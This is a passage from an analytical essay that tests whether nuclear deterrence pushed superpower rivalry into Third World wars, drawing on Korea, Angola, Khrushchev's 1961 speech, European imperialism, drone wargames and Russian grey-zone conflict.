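Korea is an even harder case for the claim that deterrence pushed war outward. The war began in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test, when the Soviet Union still could not devastate the United States. It was also large and direct. American and Chinese armies fought each other for more than two years, and the United States dropped more bombs on Korea than it had in the Pacific theatre of the Second World War.

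Chamberlin's data allow a rough comparison over a longer period. The historian John McCallum reports in *The Book of the Dead* that Chamberlin found three waves of killing, which peaked in 1949–51, the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. Violence fell sharply in the mid-1950s, just as Soviet bombers were becoming able to reach the United States. That drop would be unexpected if mutual vulnerability pushed war into the Third World. The second wave fits the claim better. It built up in the 1960s, while both superpowers were putting missiles in silos and submarines, and peaked soon after they reached rough nuclear parity around 1970.

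But deaths are a poor measure of what the superpowers were doing, and their own actions are a better guide. The second wave includes Pakistan's killings in what became Bangladesh, which grew out of a dispute within one country. It also includes the Vietnam War, to which the United States committed combat units in 1965, when it still had a large nuclear lead.

| | Before about 1970 | After about 1970 |
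|---|---|---|
| United States | Fought in Korea and Vietnam; helped to overthrow governments in Iran and Guatemala | Left Vietnam; armed guerrillas in Angola, Afghanistan and Nicaragua |
| Soviet Union | Armed North Korea and North Vietnam; carried out few operations far from its borders | Armed its allies in Angola and Ethiopia; invaded Afghanistan |

Soviet intervention did spread after nuclear parity, as we would expect if deterrence pushed war outward. But by then the Soviet Union also had long-range transport aircraft and an ocean-going navy, and the collapse of Portugal's empire had opened a new part of Africa to intervention. The United States seems mainly to have changed how it intervened. It had fought its largest Third World wars before parity, and it turned to proxies after defeat in Vietnam made another such war politically difficult.

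According to The Nation, the killing subsided considerably after the Cold War ended in 1991, although Washington and Moscow could still destroy each other. Deterrence without an active rivalry did not keep the proxy wars going. This comparison does not show how much the same rivalry would have spread without nuclear weapons.

### Khrushchev's kinds of war

On 6 January 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Communist Party officials in Moscow which wars their movement should support. In the text in the Marxists Internet Archive, he divides wars into world wars, local wars, and wars of liberation or popular uprisings.

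Khrushchev opposed world war in all circumstances. He cited an estimate by the American chemist Linus Pauling that a nuclear war could kill 500 to 750 million people within sixty days. He also opposed local wars, meaning wars between states, such as the British, French and Israeli attack on Egypt in 1956. He warned that such a small war "may develop into a world thermonuclear and missile war". He considered wars of liberation, such as those in Vietnam, Algeria and Cuba, "not only justified" but "inevitable", and said the Soviet Union would keep helping the peoples who fought them.

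Khrushchev accused some Western leaders of the behaviour that the outward claim describes. He said they were counting on local wars because they feared that a world war would destroy capitalism. He also said the United States had not joined France's war in Vietnam because it knew that China and the Soviet Union would help the other side and that the fighting could grow into a world war.

He gave a different reason for Soviet policy, saying that communists supported uprisings because the rebels were fighting for freedom against colonial rule. He did not describe Algeria as a substitute for Berlin. Fear of escalation does seem to have influenced which wars he was willing to support, since he backed guerrillas and warned against wars between states. The speech is good evidence that nuclear danger affected how the Soviet Union intervened, but weak evidence that it made Soviet leaders want to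 intervene.

Khrushchev was also under pressure from China's leaders, who had been accusing him of timidity. The speech was his account of a conference at which the Soviet and Chinese parties had clashed. In the *Current Intelligence Weekly Review*, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, CIA analysts read it largely as a defence of caution. In their summary, Khrushchev favoured "a policy of limited risks to achieve political gains" under nuclear stalemate. They expected a more aggressive Soviet programme in colonial areas, but noted that he avoided saying whether he would risk a military clash with the West.

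A Soviet party journal published Khrushchev's speech on 17 January 1961, three days before John F. Kennedy became president. *Time* reported that communists would oppose big wars and "local wars" but support national liberation wars without reservation. Kennedy took the speech as a guide to Soviet plans, urged his officials to study it, and expanded the American forces trained to fight guerrillas. In June the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee held a hearing on the speech, published as *Analysis of the Khrushchev Speech of January 6, 1961* (1961).

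By 1961, leaders on each side believed that the other was turning to smaller wars because large ones had become too dangerous. That belief could have helped spread the conflict even if it was exaggerated. A government that expects its rival to sponsor guerrillas has a reason to train its own forces for guerrilla war, and those preparations look threatening to the rival.

### Angola in 1975

Angola is a good case for testing the claim that deterrence pushed war outward, because the superpowers had reached parity, were on relatively good terms and had few interests there. *Angola: The Present Opportunity* describes the country as a "remote and improbable" place for a crisis in American foreign policy. Gerald Ford had hardly any reason to think about Angola when he became president in August 1974, but within a year he had approved a major covert operation there.

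Angola's civil war grew out of Portugal's withdrawal. After a coup in Lisbon in 1974, the new government set independence for 11 November 1975. Three armed movements had fought the Portuguese, and each now wanted to govern: the MPLA, a Marxist party strong in the capital, Luanda; the FNLA, led by Holden Roberto; and UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi.

Foreign governments soon took sides. The Soviet Union armed the MPLA. The United States helped Roberto and Savimbi, and documents described by the Office of the Historian show that it tried to send the aid through Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of neighbouring Zaire. In October South Africa's army invaded to support the MPLA's opponents. Cuba sent several thousand soldiers to help the MPLA. The MPLA held Luanda on independence day and had largely won this phase of the war by early 1976.

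Portugal's withdrawal from Angola, rather than either superpower, set the timing of their intervention there. The Indian journalist Girilal Jain pointed out in *US policy makers in a fix* that Portugal's handover date inevitably determined when Moscow acted. Washington was working to the same date. President Profiles' *Gerald R Ford Foreign affairs* recounts that a secret committee dominated by Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was funding operations in Angola before Portugal had left. If the superpowers had wanted a safe place to continue a European quarrel, they could have started years earlier.

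Nuclear caution is easier to see in how the superpowers behaved once they were involved in Angola. They worked through Cubans, Zaireans and Angolans, and their armies never met. An *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian quotes Kissinger's speech in Detroit on 24 November, in which he said that negotiations with Moscow had "lessened the chances that great-power confrontation will lead to nuclear Armageddon". Jain thought no Soviet move since the Cuban missile crisis had alarmed the United States so much, yet the American response was mild. In March 1976 Washington postponed several meetings with Soviet officials, and a spokesman said that actions like those in Angola "have their penalties", according to *Blow to detente*, a news report from the time on Papers Past.

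The United States had another strong reason to keep its role small and secret. Saigon had fallen in April 1975, and Congress did not want another Vietnam. In December the Senate voted to cut off money for the operation. Senator Dick Clark, opening a Senate hearing in early 1976, said that many people had long opposed any serious commitment to the war without a full public debate. Domestic politics could therefore have produced the same indirect and limited intervention even if neither superpower had had nuclear weapons.

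Cuba provides the most direct link between nuclear danger and the war in Angola. In *The Global Cold War*, Odd Arne Westad traces Castro's more aggressive support for foreign revolutionaries to his disappointment when Moscow backed down in the missile crisis. *Global Cold War Roundtable* (Combs, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2007) discusses this argument in a set of reviews, with a reply by Westad. If he is right, Soviet caution in 1962 helped lead Cuba to send soldiers to Africa thirteen years later. But Castro was acting on his own convictions, not seeking a substitute for a war he could not fight in Europe, and by most accounts he decided to send combat troops without waiting for Moscow's approval.

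Both superpowers had aims in Angola, expected little danger of escalation and found Angolans willing to take their weapons. Deterrence displaced the conflict there only if it was also part of why they intervened, and the evidence for that is thin. In the summer when Ford approved the operation, he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Helsinki agreement, which accepted Europe's existing borders. Neither seems to have turned to Africa because he was deterred from attacking in Europe.

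Westad believes that without American intervention Angola "would have been spared a devastating civil war", though he is uneasy about such counterfactuals and expects that the MPLA would have become just as corrupt. His claim is more convincing about the scale of the war than about whether there would have been one. The three movements were already fighting each other, and South Africa and Zaire had their own reasons to interfere. The war also continued, with interruptions, until 2002, more than a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved.

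### New states, ideology and arms

Armed groups fought for power in Angola because an empire had collapsed, and the same was true of much of the Third World. Ayoob himself gives this great weight. European governments took centuries and shed much blood to gain control of their territory and win their people's loyalty. Governments in Asia and Africa were trying to do the same in three or four decades, often within borders that colonial officials had drawn for convenience. Those borders divided ethnic groups in the Horn of Africa and left the Kurds without a state. According to the publisher of his 1995 book *The Third World Security Predicament*, Ayoob calls this early stage of state making the major underlying cause of conflict in the Third World.

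Litwak also recognised local causes. In 1988 he and Samuel Wells edited a book on superpower competition which, as Ayoob notes, accepted that regional conflicts create the conditions for outside intervention. The writers who claim that deterrence pushed conflict outward are therefore trying to explain why Americans and Russians confronted each other in the Angolan and Korean wars and not in Germany. They do not argue that deterrence explains why Angolans or Koreans fought each other.

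Westad thinks ideology mattered more than strategy even for the outsiders. He argues that American and Soviet leaders mostly meant what they said about remaking poor countries in the image of their own societies. Natalia Yegorova, a Russian historian in the roundtable, replies that he neglects power and prestige. In her view, Soviet leaders in the 1970s got involved in distant regions partly because they felt a real superpower should have global interests.

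Yegorova and Westad even disagree about the views of Karen Brutents, a senior official in the Soviet party's international department. Yegorova cites his memoirs as evidence that status was important. Westad, who interviewed him for many hours, says Brutents believed that power influenced Soviet policy but ideology determined it.

If Yegorova is right, nuclear parity may have encouraged Soviet intervention for reasons that had little to do with danger in Europe. Soviet leaders had matched America in the most important weapons and wanted an equal role in the world. The timing would be the same under the outward claim, so the spread of Soviet activity after 1970 cannot show which explanation is correct.

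Ideology also explains some cases poorly. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its civilian allies killed about half a million suspected communists. The Nation reports that the Soviet Union sent weapons to that government because it wanted influence with the army and feared losing ground to China. The United States was helping the same army. Moscow later armed Saddam Hussein while he was suppressing Iraq's communists. These cases also fit poorly with the claim that deterrence pushed superpower conflict outward, because the two superpowers were supplying the same side.

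Imported weapons made many of these wars easier to start and harder to stop. Ayoob gives the example of Pakistan, which decided to fight India in 1965 partly because it believed its advantage in modern weapons would soon disappear. By the 1980s more countries were selling arms, so buyers could fight longer without worrying about any one supplier's disapproval. The superpowers used arms to win clients, so this cause overlaps with their rivalry. But exporters also sold weapons for profit, and would have done so even if something other than deterrence had kept the peace in Europe.

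### Mueller's objection

The arguments so far assume that nuclear weapons kept the peace in Europe. In his 1988 article *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist John Mueller denied that they were needed for this. He wrote again in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, a 2018 essay in Foreign Affairs, that nuclear weapons "were not necessary to deter a third world war". He argued that the great powers had already learned from two world wars that another would be ruinous.

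A paper in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* replies that nobody can prove or disprove this. It adds that nuclear weapons left no doubt about the consequences of war, which reduced the temptation to gamble on a clever surprise attack. Waltz makes a similar point by noting that Hitler believed he could succeed where Louis XIV, Napoleon and Wilhelm II had failed, even though coalitions had defeated all three.

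If Mueller is right, much of the claim that war was pushed outward could still be true, but with a different cause. Leaders who feared another conventional world war would also have had reason to avoid fighting in Europe and compete in safer places. Nuclear weapons would then be only one of several things that made Europe too dangerous. The claim would be weaker still if neither superpower had wanted to conquer the other's half of the continent, because there would then have been no European war to displace.

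The location of the worst fighting also suggests that nuclear weapons were only part of the explanation. The deadliest battlefields in Chamberlin's account form a crescent from Lebanon through South and Southeast Asia to Korea. McCallum observes that land empires fought some of the bloodiest wars of the mid-nineteenth century in much the same regions, during an earlier long peace among the European powers. Chamberlin attributes the violence to the weapons that the Second World War left across Asia and to the collapse of the Japanese and European empires, which left nobody clearly in charge. Europe, by contrast, had precise borders with large armies on both sides.

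### Who died, and how to count them

Chamberlin's total is about 20 million dead, but reviewers differ on which deaths it covers. The Nation says it counts people killed in conflicts related to the Cold War. McCallum says it counts people killed in all international conflicts and civil wars in the forty-five years after the Second World War, most of them civilians. A description of the book on the Eisenhower Presidential Library site mentions more than 14 million dead, which probably refers to the Asian crescent alone, since Chamberlin places seven in ten of the deaths there.

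Chamberlin himself seems to attribute the whole total to the Cold War. He compares it to more than three My Lai massacres a day for forty-five years, referring to the American killing of Vietnamese villagers in 1968. He counts 400 deaths at My Lai, so three such massacres a day would come to just under 20 million. The figure is a useful measure of how violent the "long peace" was for people outside Europe, but it includes wars that would have happened without any superpower.

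The choice of measure also affects which places appear to have suffered most. Chamberlin counts total deaths, which draws attention to populous countries. McCallum notes that the Indonesian massacres killed about 0.5 per cent of the population, while Guatemala's civil war killed perhaps 200,000 people in a country of six million, or more than 3 per cent. Angola lies outside the crescent.

The table separates how some of these conflicts began from what outside powers did. The figure for Afghanistan comes from Humanity's *Violence, Structural Change, and Absences in New Histories of the Cold War*, and the others come from The Nation.

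| Conflict | Estimated deaths | How it began | What outside powers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese civil war, from 1946 | 2 to 2.5 million | Nationalists and Communists fought for control of China | The United States armed the Nationalists; the Soviet Union helped Mao in Manchuria |
| Korea, 1950–53 | More than 3 million | North Korea invaded the South, with Soviet and Chinese approval | The United States and China sent armies |
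| East Pakistan, 1971 | Hundreds of thousands, perhaps a million | Pakistan's government attacked its own citizens | The United States and China armed Pakistan |
| Iran and Iraq, 1980–88 | 680,000 | Iraq invaded Iran | The United States armed both sides; the Soviet Union armed Iraq |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Close to 1 million | Afghans rebelled against a communist government, and the Soviet Union invaded | The United States armed the rebels |

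Afghanistan is the only case in which a superpower's own invasion turned a local revolt into a war on this scale. Korea is the clearest case of a superpower enlarging a war. The North's leader, Kim Il-sung, took the initiative, and Koreans had been killing each other in large numbers since 1948. But American bombing destroyed more than half of 18 of the North's 22 largest cities, which no Korean army could have done. American intervention also saved South Korea's government, so some Koreans gained something from the larger war.

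Superpowers sometimes prolonged a war deliberately. According to The Nation, Moscow gave Iraq enough help to keep fighting Iran but not enough to win. Westad found that American pressure made it harder for the Soviet Union to find a way out of Afghanistan, at least until early 1987. The superpowers are most clearly responsible for deaths in the wars they began, and next for deaths that occurred because they prolonged a war, though nobody can say how many people would have lived if the fighting had ended sooner.

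Deterrence can explain fewer deaths than superpower intervention as a whole can. The Chinese civil war and the Korean War together killed more than five million people, about a quarter of Chamberlin's total, and both ended before the Soviet Union could have devastated the United States.

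## Is this the same logic that sent European rivalry overseas?

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the European great powers went ninety-nine years without a war that involved all of them. They often consulted one another in crises, an arrangement that historians call the Concert of Europe. Some of them fought in the Crimea in the 1850s and in the wars that unified Italy and Germany, but those wars stayed limited. Over the same century they conquered nearly all of Africa and much of Asia. According to the diversion argument, powers that restrained themselves in Europe took their rivalry abroad, where they could compete for land and influence without fighting each other.

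European statesmen sometimes diverted rivalry overseas deliberately. Germany had taken Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, encouraged the French to take Tunisia, partly so they would think less about the lost provinces. France occupied Tunisia in 1881, and Italy, which had also wanted Tunisia, joined a defensive alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary the next year.

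If the diversion argument is right, great powers were already moving their rivalries overseas before nuclear weapons, which may only have given them a new reason to do so. But the argument's two best-known versions explain this displacement by different causes than the nuclear paradox does.

### Morgenthau on colonial land

In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), the political scientist Hans Morgenthau argued that the chance to take land overseas helped keep the European balance of power fairly moderate for long periods before 1914. Governments measured power largely by territory, and taking land from a strong neighbour was much more dangerous than taking it in Africa, Asia or the Americas. A state that could expand abroad therefore seldom put its full strength into the struggle in Europe.

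Colonial land also gave diplomats something to trade. Suppose Ardia wants a province of Cassa, the poor country across the sea. Belmar would normally object, because the province would make Ardia stronger. But if Belmar takes another province of about the same value, the balance between them stays the same, and neither has given up anything of its own. Morgenthau's examples include the 1907 agreement in which Britain and Russia divided Persia into spheres of influence.

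Morgenthau called the overseas land into which European powers could expand "politically empty spaces", meaning that no great power had yet claimed it, although people lived there and had governments. His argument depends on those people being too weak to make conquest as dangerous as a war in Europe.

He thought eighteenth-century France showed the trade-off. It neglected its colonies when it pressed hard against its neighbours, and eased that pressure when it gave the colonies more attention. We would expect this pattern if rivalry moved between the two places, but also if France had too few soldiers and too little money for both.

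Morgenthau mainly argues that Europeans could be moderate at home because they had room to expand abroad. In the outward version of the nuclear paradox, the superpowers competed abroad because fighting at home had become too dangerous. Once there is no room left to expand, peace at the centre is in danger if Morgenthau is right, but if fear of destruction keeps the peace, the rivals remain deterred and have fewer places to compete.

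By 1948 Morgenthau thought the balance of power covered the whole earth and that no empty space remained to absorb its pressures. He did not foresee how much of the superpowers' competition would take place in the former colonies.

### Schmitt's lines

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, gave a legal version of the argument in *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950). He wrote that European rulers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries recognised "amity lines" in the Atlantic. The southern line ran roughly along the Tropic of Cancer or the equator, and the western line ran through the Azores or the Canary Islands. Peace treaties applied only on the European side, so French, English and Spanish captains could attack one another and seize land beyond the lines without breaking the peace in Europe.

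Schmitt believed this helped Europeans limit their own wars. In his account, European states came to treat one another as lawful enemies rather than criminals or heretics, so they could fight for limited aims and then make peace. He called this the bracketing of war. Like Morgenthau, he thought space outside Europe made this restraint possible, and he held that the limits did not apply there.

The dates fit this account badly. In the period when Schmitt's lines mattered most, Europe went through the French wars of religion and the Thirty Years' War, which killed several million people. In the Seven Years' War of 1756–63, Britain and France fought in Europe, North America and India at the same time. Garrett Mattingly's *No Peace Beyond What Line?* (1963) also questioned whether diplomats had really agreed on such a line at the peace of 1559, where the story usually begins.

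Schmitt had a motive for idealising the old order, because he blamed its collapse partly on the victors of 1918, who had treated Germany as a criminal for waging war. He is more convincing in his narrower claim that Europeans applied different rules to different people. Many nineteenth-century lawyers held that the laws of war protected "civilised" states but not the peoples those states were conquering. That double standard made colonial wars crueller, but it doesn't follow that cruelty abroad kept Europe peaceful.

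### Five points of comparison

Neither Morgenthau nor Schmitt was comparing colonial expansion with a secure nuclear stalemate, which did not exist when they wrote. Litwak's claim that the balance of terror deflected competition is only about the Cold War. McCallum discusses the two periods together, but mainly to point out that some of the worst killing happened in the same regions. The table's comparison is an inference from the history and goes further than any of these writers do.

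| | European powers, 1815–1914 | Superpowers, 1945–91 |
|---|---|---|
| What restrained war at the centre | Memories of the Napoleonic wars, fear of revolution and a settlement most governments accepted | Fear of nuclear destruction, and perhaps of any third world war |
| What drew rivals outward | Land, trade, prestige and weak opponents | Uncommitted governments, ideology, status and fear of the other's gains |
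| How they competed | Mostly by conquest and annexation | Mostly through clients and proxies, sometimes with their own armies |
| What local people could do | Resist, or bargain until the empires agreed on a border | Seek aid from either side, or threaten to change sides |
| Whether conflict returned to the centre | A general war began in 1914 | The superpowers never went to war with each other |

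Nineteenth-century restraint was easier to lose than nuclear restraint. It depended on governments that were fairly satisfied with the 1815 settlement and remembered the Napoleonic Wars, and by 1914 nobody in power had lived through those wars. Mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack restrains even governments that hate each other. The contrast is weaker if Mueller is right that memories of two world wars would have kept the peace after 1945 even without nuclear weapons.

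The choice between conquest and proxies affected how long the competition could last. Annexation left less of the periphery to compete for, because once Britain had annexed a territory, France could take it only by attacking Britain. Europeans ruled about a tenth of Africa in 1880 and about nine-tenths by 1914. A Cold War client could change sides after a coup, so the superpowers could compete for the same country repeatedly. This may be why the European powers had nearly run out of places to compete overseas by 1914, while the superpowers still had some when their rivalry ended.

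Local rulers in the nineteenth century could buy European rifles and play one empire off against another, but few did so successfully for long. In Africa, only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent in 1914. Client governments in the Cold War were in a stronger position because their states were recognised and their patrons feared losing them. Ethiopia and Somalia even swapped patrons in the late 1970s. But this bargaining power belonged to governments and armed movements, and it did little for villagers whose government used the extra weapons against its own people.

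The end of colonial expansion can explain at most a small part of the First World War, which began with a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. The war seems to support Morgenthau because it started soon after the Europeans had run out of easy land, and quarrels over Morocco had worsened relations between Germany and France. But if colonial rivalry had simply moved back to Europe, Britain should have fought France and Russia, its main colonial rivals for most of the preceding century. Instead, it settled its colonial disputes with them in 1904 and 1907 and then fought on their side.

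The superpowers' rivalry did not come home in this way, but great-power competition is no longer mainly peripheral. CISAC's summary of Litwak's talk describes the United States, Russia and China as competing over vital interests in Ukraine and Taiwan, even though assured retaliation is still essential to stability. If so, the ability to retaliate does not by itself push competition to distant places. Litwak also thinks the nuclear balance is becoming less stable, because each power has more reason to strike first at the other's nuclear command systems through cyberspace or outer space. These two developments could be connected, but China's growing power is also an obvious cause of the competition over Taiwan.

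### Must rivalry come out somewhere?

In the simplest versions of both arguments, rivalry is a fixed quantity that will come out elsewhere if it is blocked in one place. The British geographer Halford Mackinder described social forces in a similar way in 1904, when he warned that, with the world fully occupied, their explosions would no longer dissipate in unknown space and would echo back from the far side of the globe.

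The image of displaced conflict doesn't specify what quantity is being displaced. Military effort is roughly fixed over a short period, because a treasury can spend only so much in a year and a regiment can't be in two places at once. Hostility isn't fixed, because governments can settle disputes or start new ones. The number of deaths is even less fixed, since the same number of rifles may kill far more people in a country whose government is collapsing than on a guarded border.

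Suppose the rivalry between Ardia and Belmar kills 1,000 people a year in the valley and 200 in Cassa. After both countries get submarines, deaths in the valley fall to 100 a year. The share of the violence displaced is the rise in yearly deaths in Cassa divided by the fall of 900 in the valley.

| Deaths a year in Cassa afterwards | Share displaced | Total deaths a year (previously 1,200) |
|---|---|---|
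| 2,000 | 200% | 2,100 |
| 1,100 | 100% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 33% | 600 |
| 200 | 0% | 300 |
| 100 | −11% | 200 |

Rivalry is a fixed quantity only if the share is 100 per cent, and the logic of deterrence doesn't require it to be. At 33 per cent, total deaths halve, but deaths in Cassa rise to two and a half times their previous level. So people who credit deterrence with saving lives and people who blame it for wars in poor countries could both be right.

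Restraint can also reduce conflict both in Europe and overseas. In the eighteenth century Britain and France fought each other in North America, the Caribbean and India as well as in Europe. Between 1815 and 1914 they did not go to war with each other anywhere. Peace among Europeans at home therefore came with more peace among them overseas, the opposite of what Schmitt's lines would lead us to expect. The violence that continued overseas was mostly the conquest of Africans and Asians who had no part in Europe's quarrels.

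That conquest may have had its own causes. Sutton, in *Revisiting Approaches to British Imperialism*, describes two explanations that have dominated histories of the British Empire. In one, officials pursuing the national interest expanded the empire in response to crises at its edges. In the other, called gentlemanly capitalism, an alliance of sectional interests at home drove expansion. *The emergence of global power politics*, a thesis on imperialism and American expansion between 1870 and 1914, emphasises the uneven spread of industry and the ideas of social progress that empires used to justify themselves.

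None of these explanations depends on a blocked rivalry in Europe, though all are compatible with one. Officials concerned with the national interest were often thinking about France or Russia. Belgium is harder to explain as diversion because it was a small, neutral country with no great-power struggle to redirect, yet its king still acquired the Congo.

Peace in Europe may also simply free soldiers and money. A government that no longer expects an invasion can send regiments overseas, whether its neighbour is a deterred enemy or a friend. On this view, peace makes expansion easier but gives no reason for it, and the government could instead use the savings to build railways or cut taxes.

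Western colonisation between the eighteenth and twentieth centuries fits several of these accounts. States were most likely to take colonies when economic competition among them was most intense, when their societies were more militarised, and when they were powerful relative to other states. The link with economic competition suggests a separate cause. The link with militarisation counts against the idea that preparing for war at home leaves less energy for empire. But it would also fit heavily armed rivals who were afraid to fight each other and expanded abroad instead.

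Some states have safe borders because a hostile neighbour is deterred, others because the neighbour is friendly. Comparing the two groups would help show whether safe borders divert rivalry overseas or merely free resources for expansion. If they merely free resources, both groups should expand about equally, and into wherever land or trade is most profitable. If they divert rivalry, the states with deterred enemies should expand more, and into places their enemies want, even poor ones.

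Timing would help test the other possibilities. If outward expansion has separate causes, it should follow local revolts, new technology or changes in trade, and a sudden improvement in security at the centre should have little effect on it. If restraint lowers total conflict, clashes between the rivals should fall abroad as well as at home. Researchers would still need to count violence against local people separately.

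Private records could show whether leaders saw expansion abroad as a substitute for something they had given up at home. Bismarck clearly hoped the French would see it that way, but many did not. The nationalist Paul Déroulède is said to have told Jules Ferry, the prime minister who took Tunisia, that he had lost two sisters, meaning Alsace and Lorraine, and Ferry was offering him twenty servants. By 1914 France had an empire many times its own size, but when war came it still made recovering the two provinces one of its aims.

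## How much conflict now fits below the threshold of major war?

European rivals in the nineteenth century mostly went overseas to compete without risking a general war. A government today can hurt a rival much closer to home. It can disrupt the rival's banks with a cyberattack, fly an unarmed drone along its coast, or pay a petty criminal to set fire to an arms factory, and expect none of these to start a war. Security writers call this grey-zone conflict, meaning hostile action that goes beyond ordinary peacetime rivalry but stays short of open war.

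These methods make an attack safer for the attacker in different ways. A cyber attack can hide who is responsible, at least for a while. A drone puts no pilot at risk. A government that hires an arsonist can deny any part in the fire. If Ardia's leaders expect less retaliation, they will find more kinds of attack worth trying.

Denial can work even when nobody believes it. In 2014, Russian soldiers in disguise, nicknamed "little green men", took Crimea from Ukraine. Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2022), in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?*, suggest that the disguise was less useful for hiding the soldiers' identity than for giving Western leaders an excuse to do nothing. An openly admitted attack would have made inaction more embarrassing.

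### Drones and retaliation

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, argues that states generally retaliate less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, because people are less angry about losing a machine and see less need to destroy the weapons that shot it down.

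The two Turkish incidents are weak evidence on their own, because the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran seven games with 28 players who had military experience. In each, a team of three to five acted as planners at an American air operations centre. Katunia, a fictional country, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally, and the team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

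Lin-Greenberg assigned the players at random and varied only the type of aircraft lost. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and three lost a plane with a crew of four, all of whom died.

| What the teams proposed or discussed | Drone teams (of 4) | Crewed-aircraft teams (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover bodies or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
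| Worry that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Most teams in both groups worried about looking weak, so concern for reputation doesn't explain why the groups differed over how much force the loss justified.

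If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance of those three all being assigned to the crewed-aircraft games. This is fairly good evidence that the aircraft mattered, but seven games are too few to estimate how much.

The games also cannot separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of four deaths. Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 American officers helps because it varied whether the pilot died, was captured or escaped. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose a stronger response for a crewed aircraft than for a drone, even when the pilot survived.

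All of this evidence concerns how Americans respond to losing an unarmed drone. A country whose people die in a drone attack may respond very differently. India and Pakistan fought with drones on a large scale in May 2025, and within three days India was striking Pakistani air bases.

Drones may also lead to more confrontations. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expected no retaliation were more willing to shoot down a drone. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of his talk there, reports that he also thinks leaders are more willing to use force when they risk no lives. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate.

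The total danger depends on whether drones reduce the risk per incident by more than they increase the number of incidents. Suppose Ardia and Belmar have four incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to a wider war. Drones cut that chance to 1 per cent. If they also raise the number of incidents to 10, the expected number of wider wars falls from 0.2 a year to 0.1. If they raise it to 30, the expected number rises to 0.3. The wargames give some idea of how much drones reduce the risk per incident, but very little of how many more incidents they cause.

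### Deterred, or just economical?

Ardia might choose limited attacks because it is afraid to invade, or because a raid would bring a larger net gain even without the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the valley is worth 10 to Ardia, and an invasion would win it with losses of 4. A raid would gain 4 with losses of 1. Without nuclear weapons, Ardia would invade, because an invasion would be worth 6 and a raid only 3. If invading carries a 0.4 per cent chance of a nuclear war in which Ardia would lose 1,000, an invasion is worth only 2, so deterrence leads Ardia to raid instead.

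But if Belmar's army is strong enough to raise the cost of an invasion to 8, an invasion is worth only 2 to Ardia even without nuclear weapons. Ardia would then choose the raid anyway, so an observer would see the same raid in both cases.

Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *The Shadow of Deterrence*, modeled two explanations for limited attacks and looked for a way to tell them apart. If fear of a larger war holds an attacker back, its attacks should be milder where the defender is more willing to go to war. If limited attacks are just more efficient, that willingness should make little difference.

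They tested this on Russia, which has intervened both in NATO countries and in countries the alliance was unlikely to defend. Their article for E-IR, a website on international relations, describes an analysis of 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018. Russia acted less intensely against NATO members, relying more on cyber attacks and election interference. It was more willing to use special forces where it had less to fear from NATO.

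They also compare three countries. Estonia joined NATO in 2004, and when it removed a Soviet-era statue in 2007, Russia responded with cyber attacks that the Estonian police could handle. Georgia had only a loose promise of future membership in 2008, and Russia openly sent in regular forces. Ukraine had no formal NATO protection either, but it bordered several members. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and backed separatists in the east, but held back from an open invasion.

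Gannon and colleagues point out that Russia had more at stake in Ukraine than in Georgia because of its naval base at Sevastopol. If Russia had considered only its own interests, it should have used more force in Ukraine. But Georgia was much smaller and easier to defeat, so the efficiency explanation can account for the contrast too. NATO members also tend to be richer than Russia's other neighbours and to have fewer armed separatists for Moscow to supply. The 2024 article claims only that NATO's threat restrained Russia "in part", and the evidence supports that limited claim.

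If deterrence is the reason a state chooses limited attacks, stopping them can lead to a larger attack. Suppose Belmar trains better border guards, and Ardia's gain from a raid falls from 4 to 2. The raid's net value is now only 1, while an invasion's is still 2, so Ardia invades.

In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Gannon and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain the build-up. The United States had committed $2.5 billion in aid to Ukraine since 2014, and the Russian-backed separatists were slowly losing. Gannon and colleagues weren't sure that Russia would attack, but warned that the failure of its limited war could push it towards open war. The full-scale invasion the next month counts in favour of their model, though Russia also seems to have expected a much easier victory than it got.

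### The war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine went far beyond the grey zone, but both Russia and NATO still limited the war. Russian leaders made nuclear threats, and NATO governments refused to send troops to fight, supplying weapons, intelligence and training instead. Russia has not openly attacked the bases in NATO countries through which the weapons pass, although destroying them would help its army at the front.

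This ceiling protected Russia and NATO countries much better than it protected Ukrainians. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and no ally had promised to fight for it, which made it part of NATO's periphery. Russian missiles have hit its cities for almost five years, and the war has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of Russian and Ukrainian soldiers.

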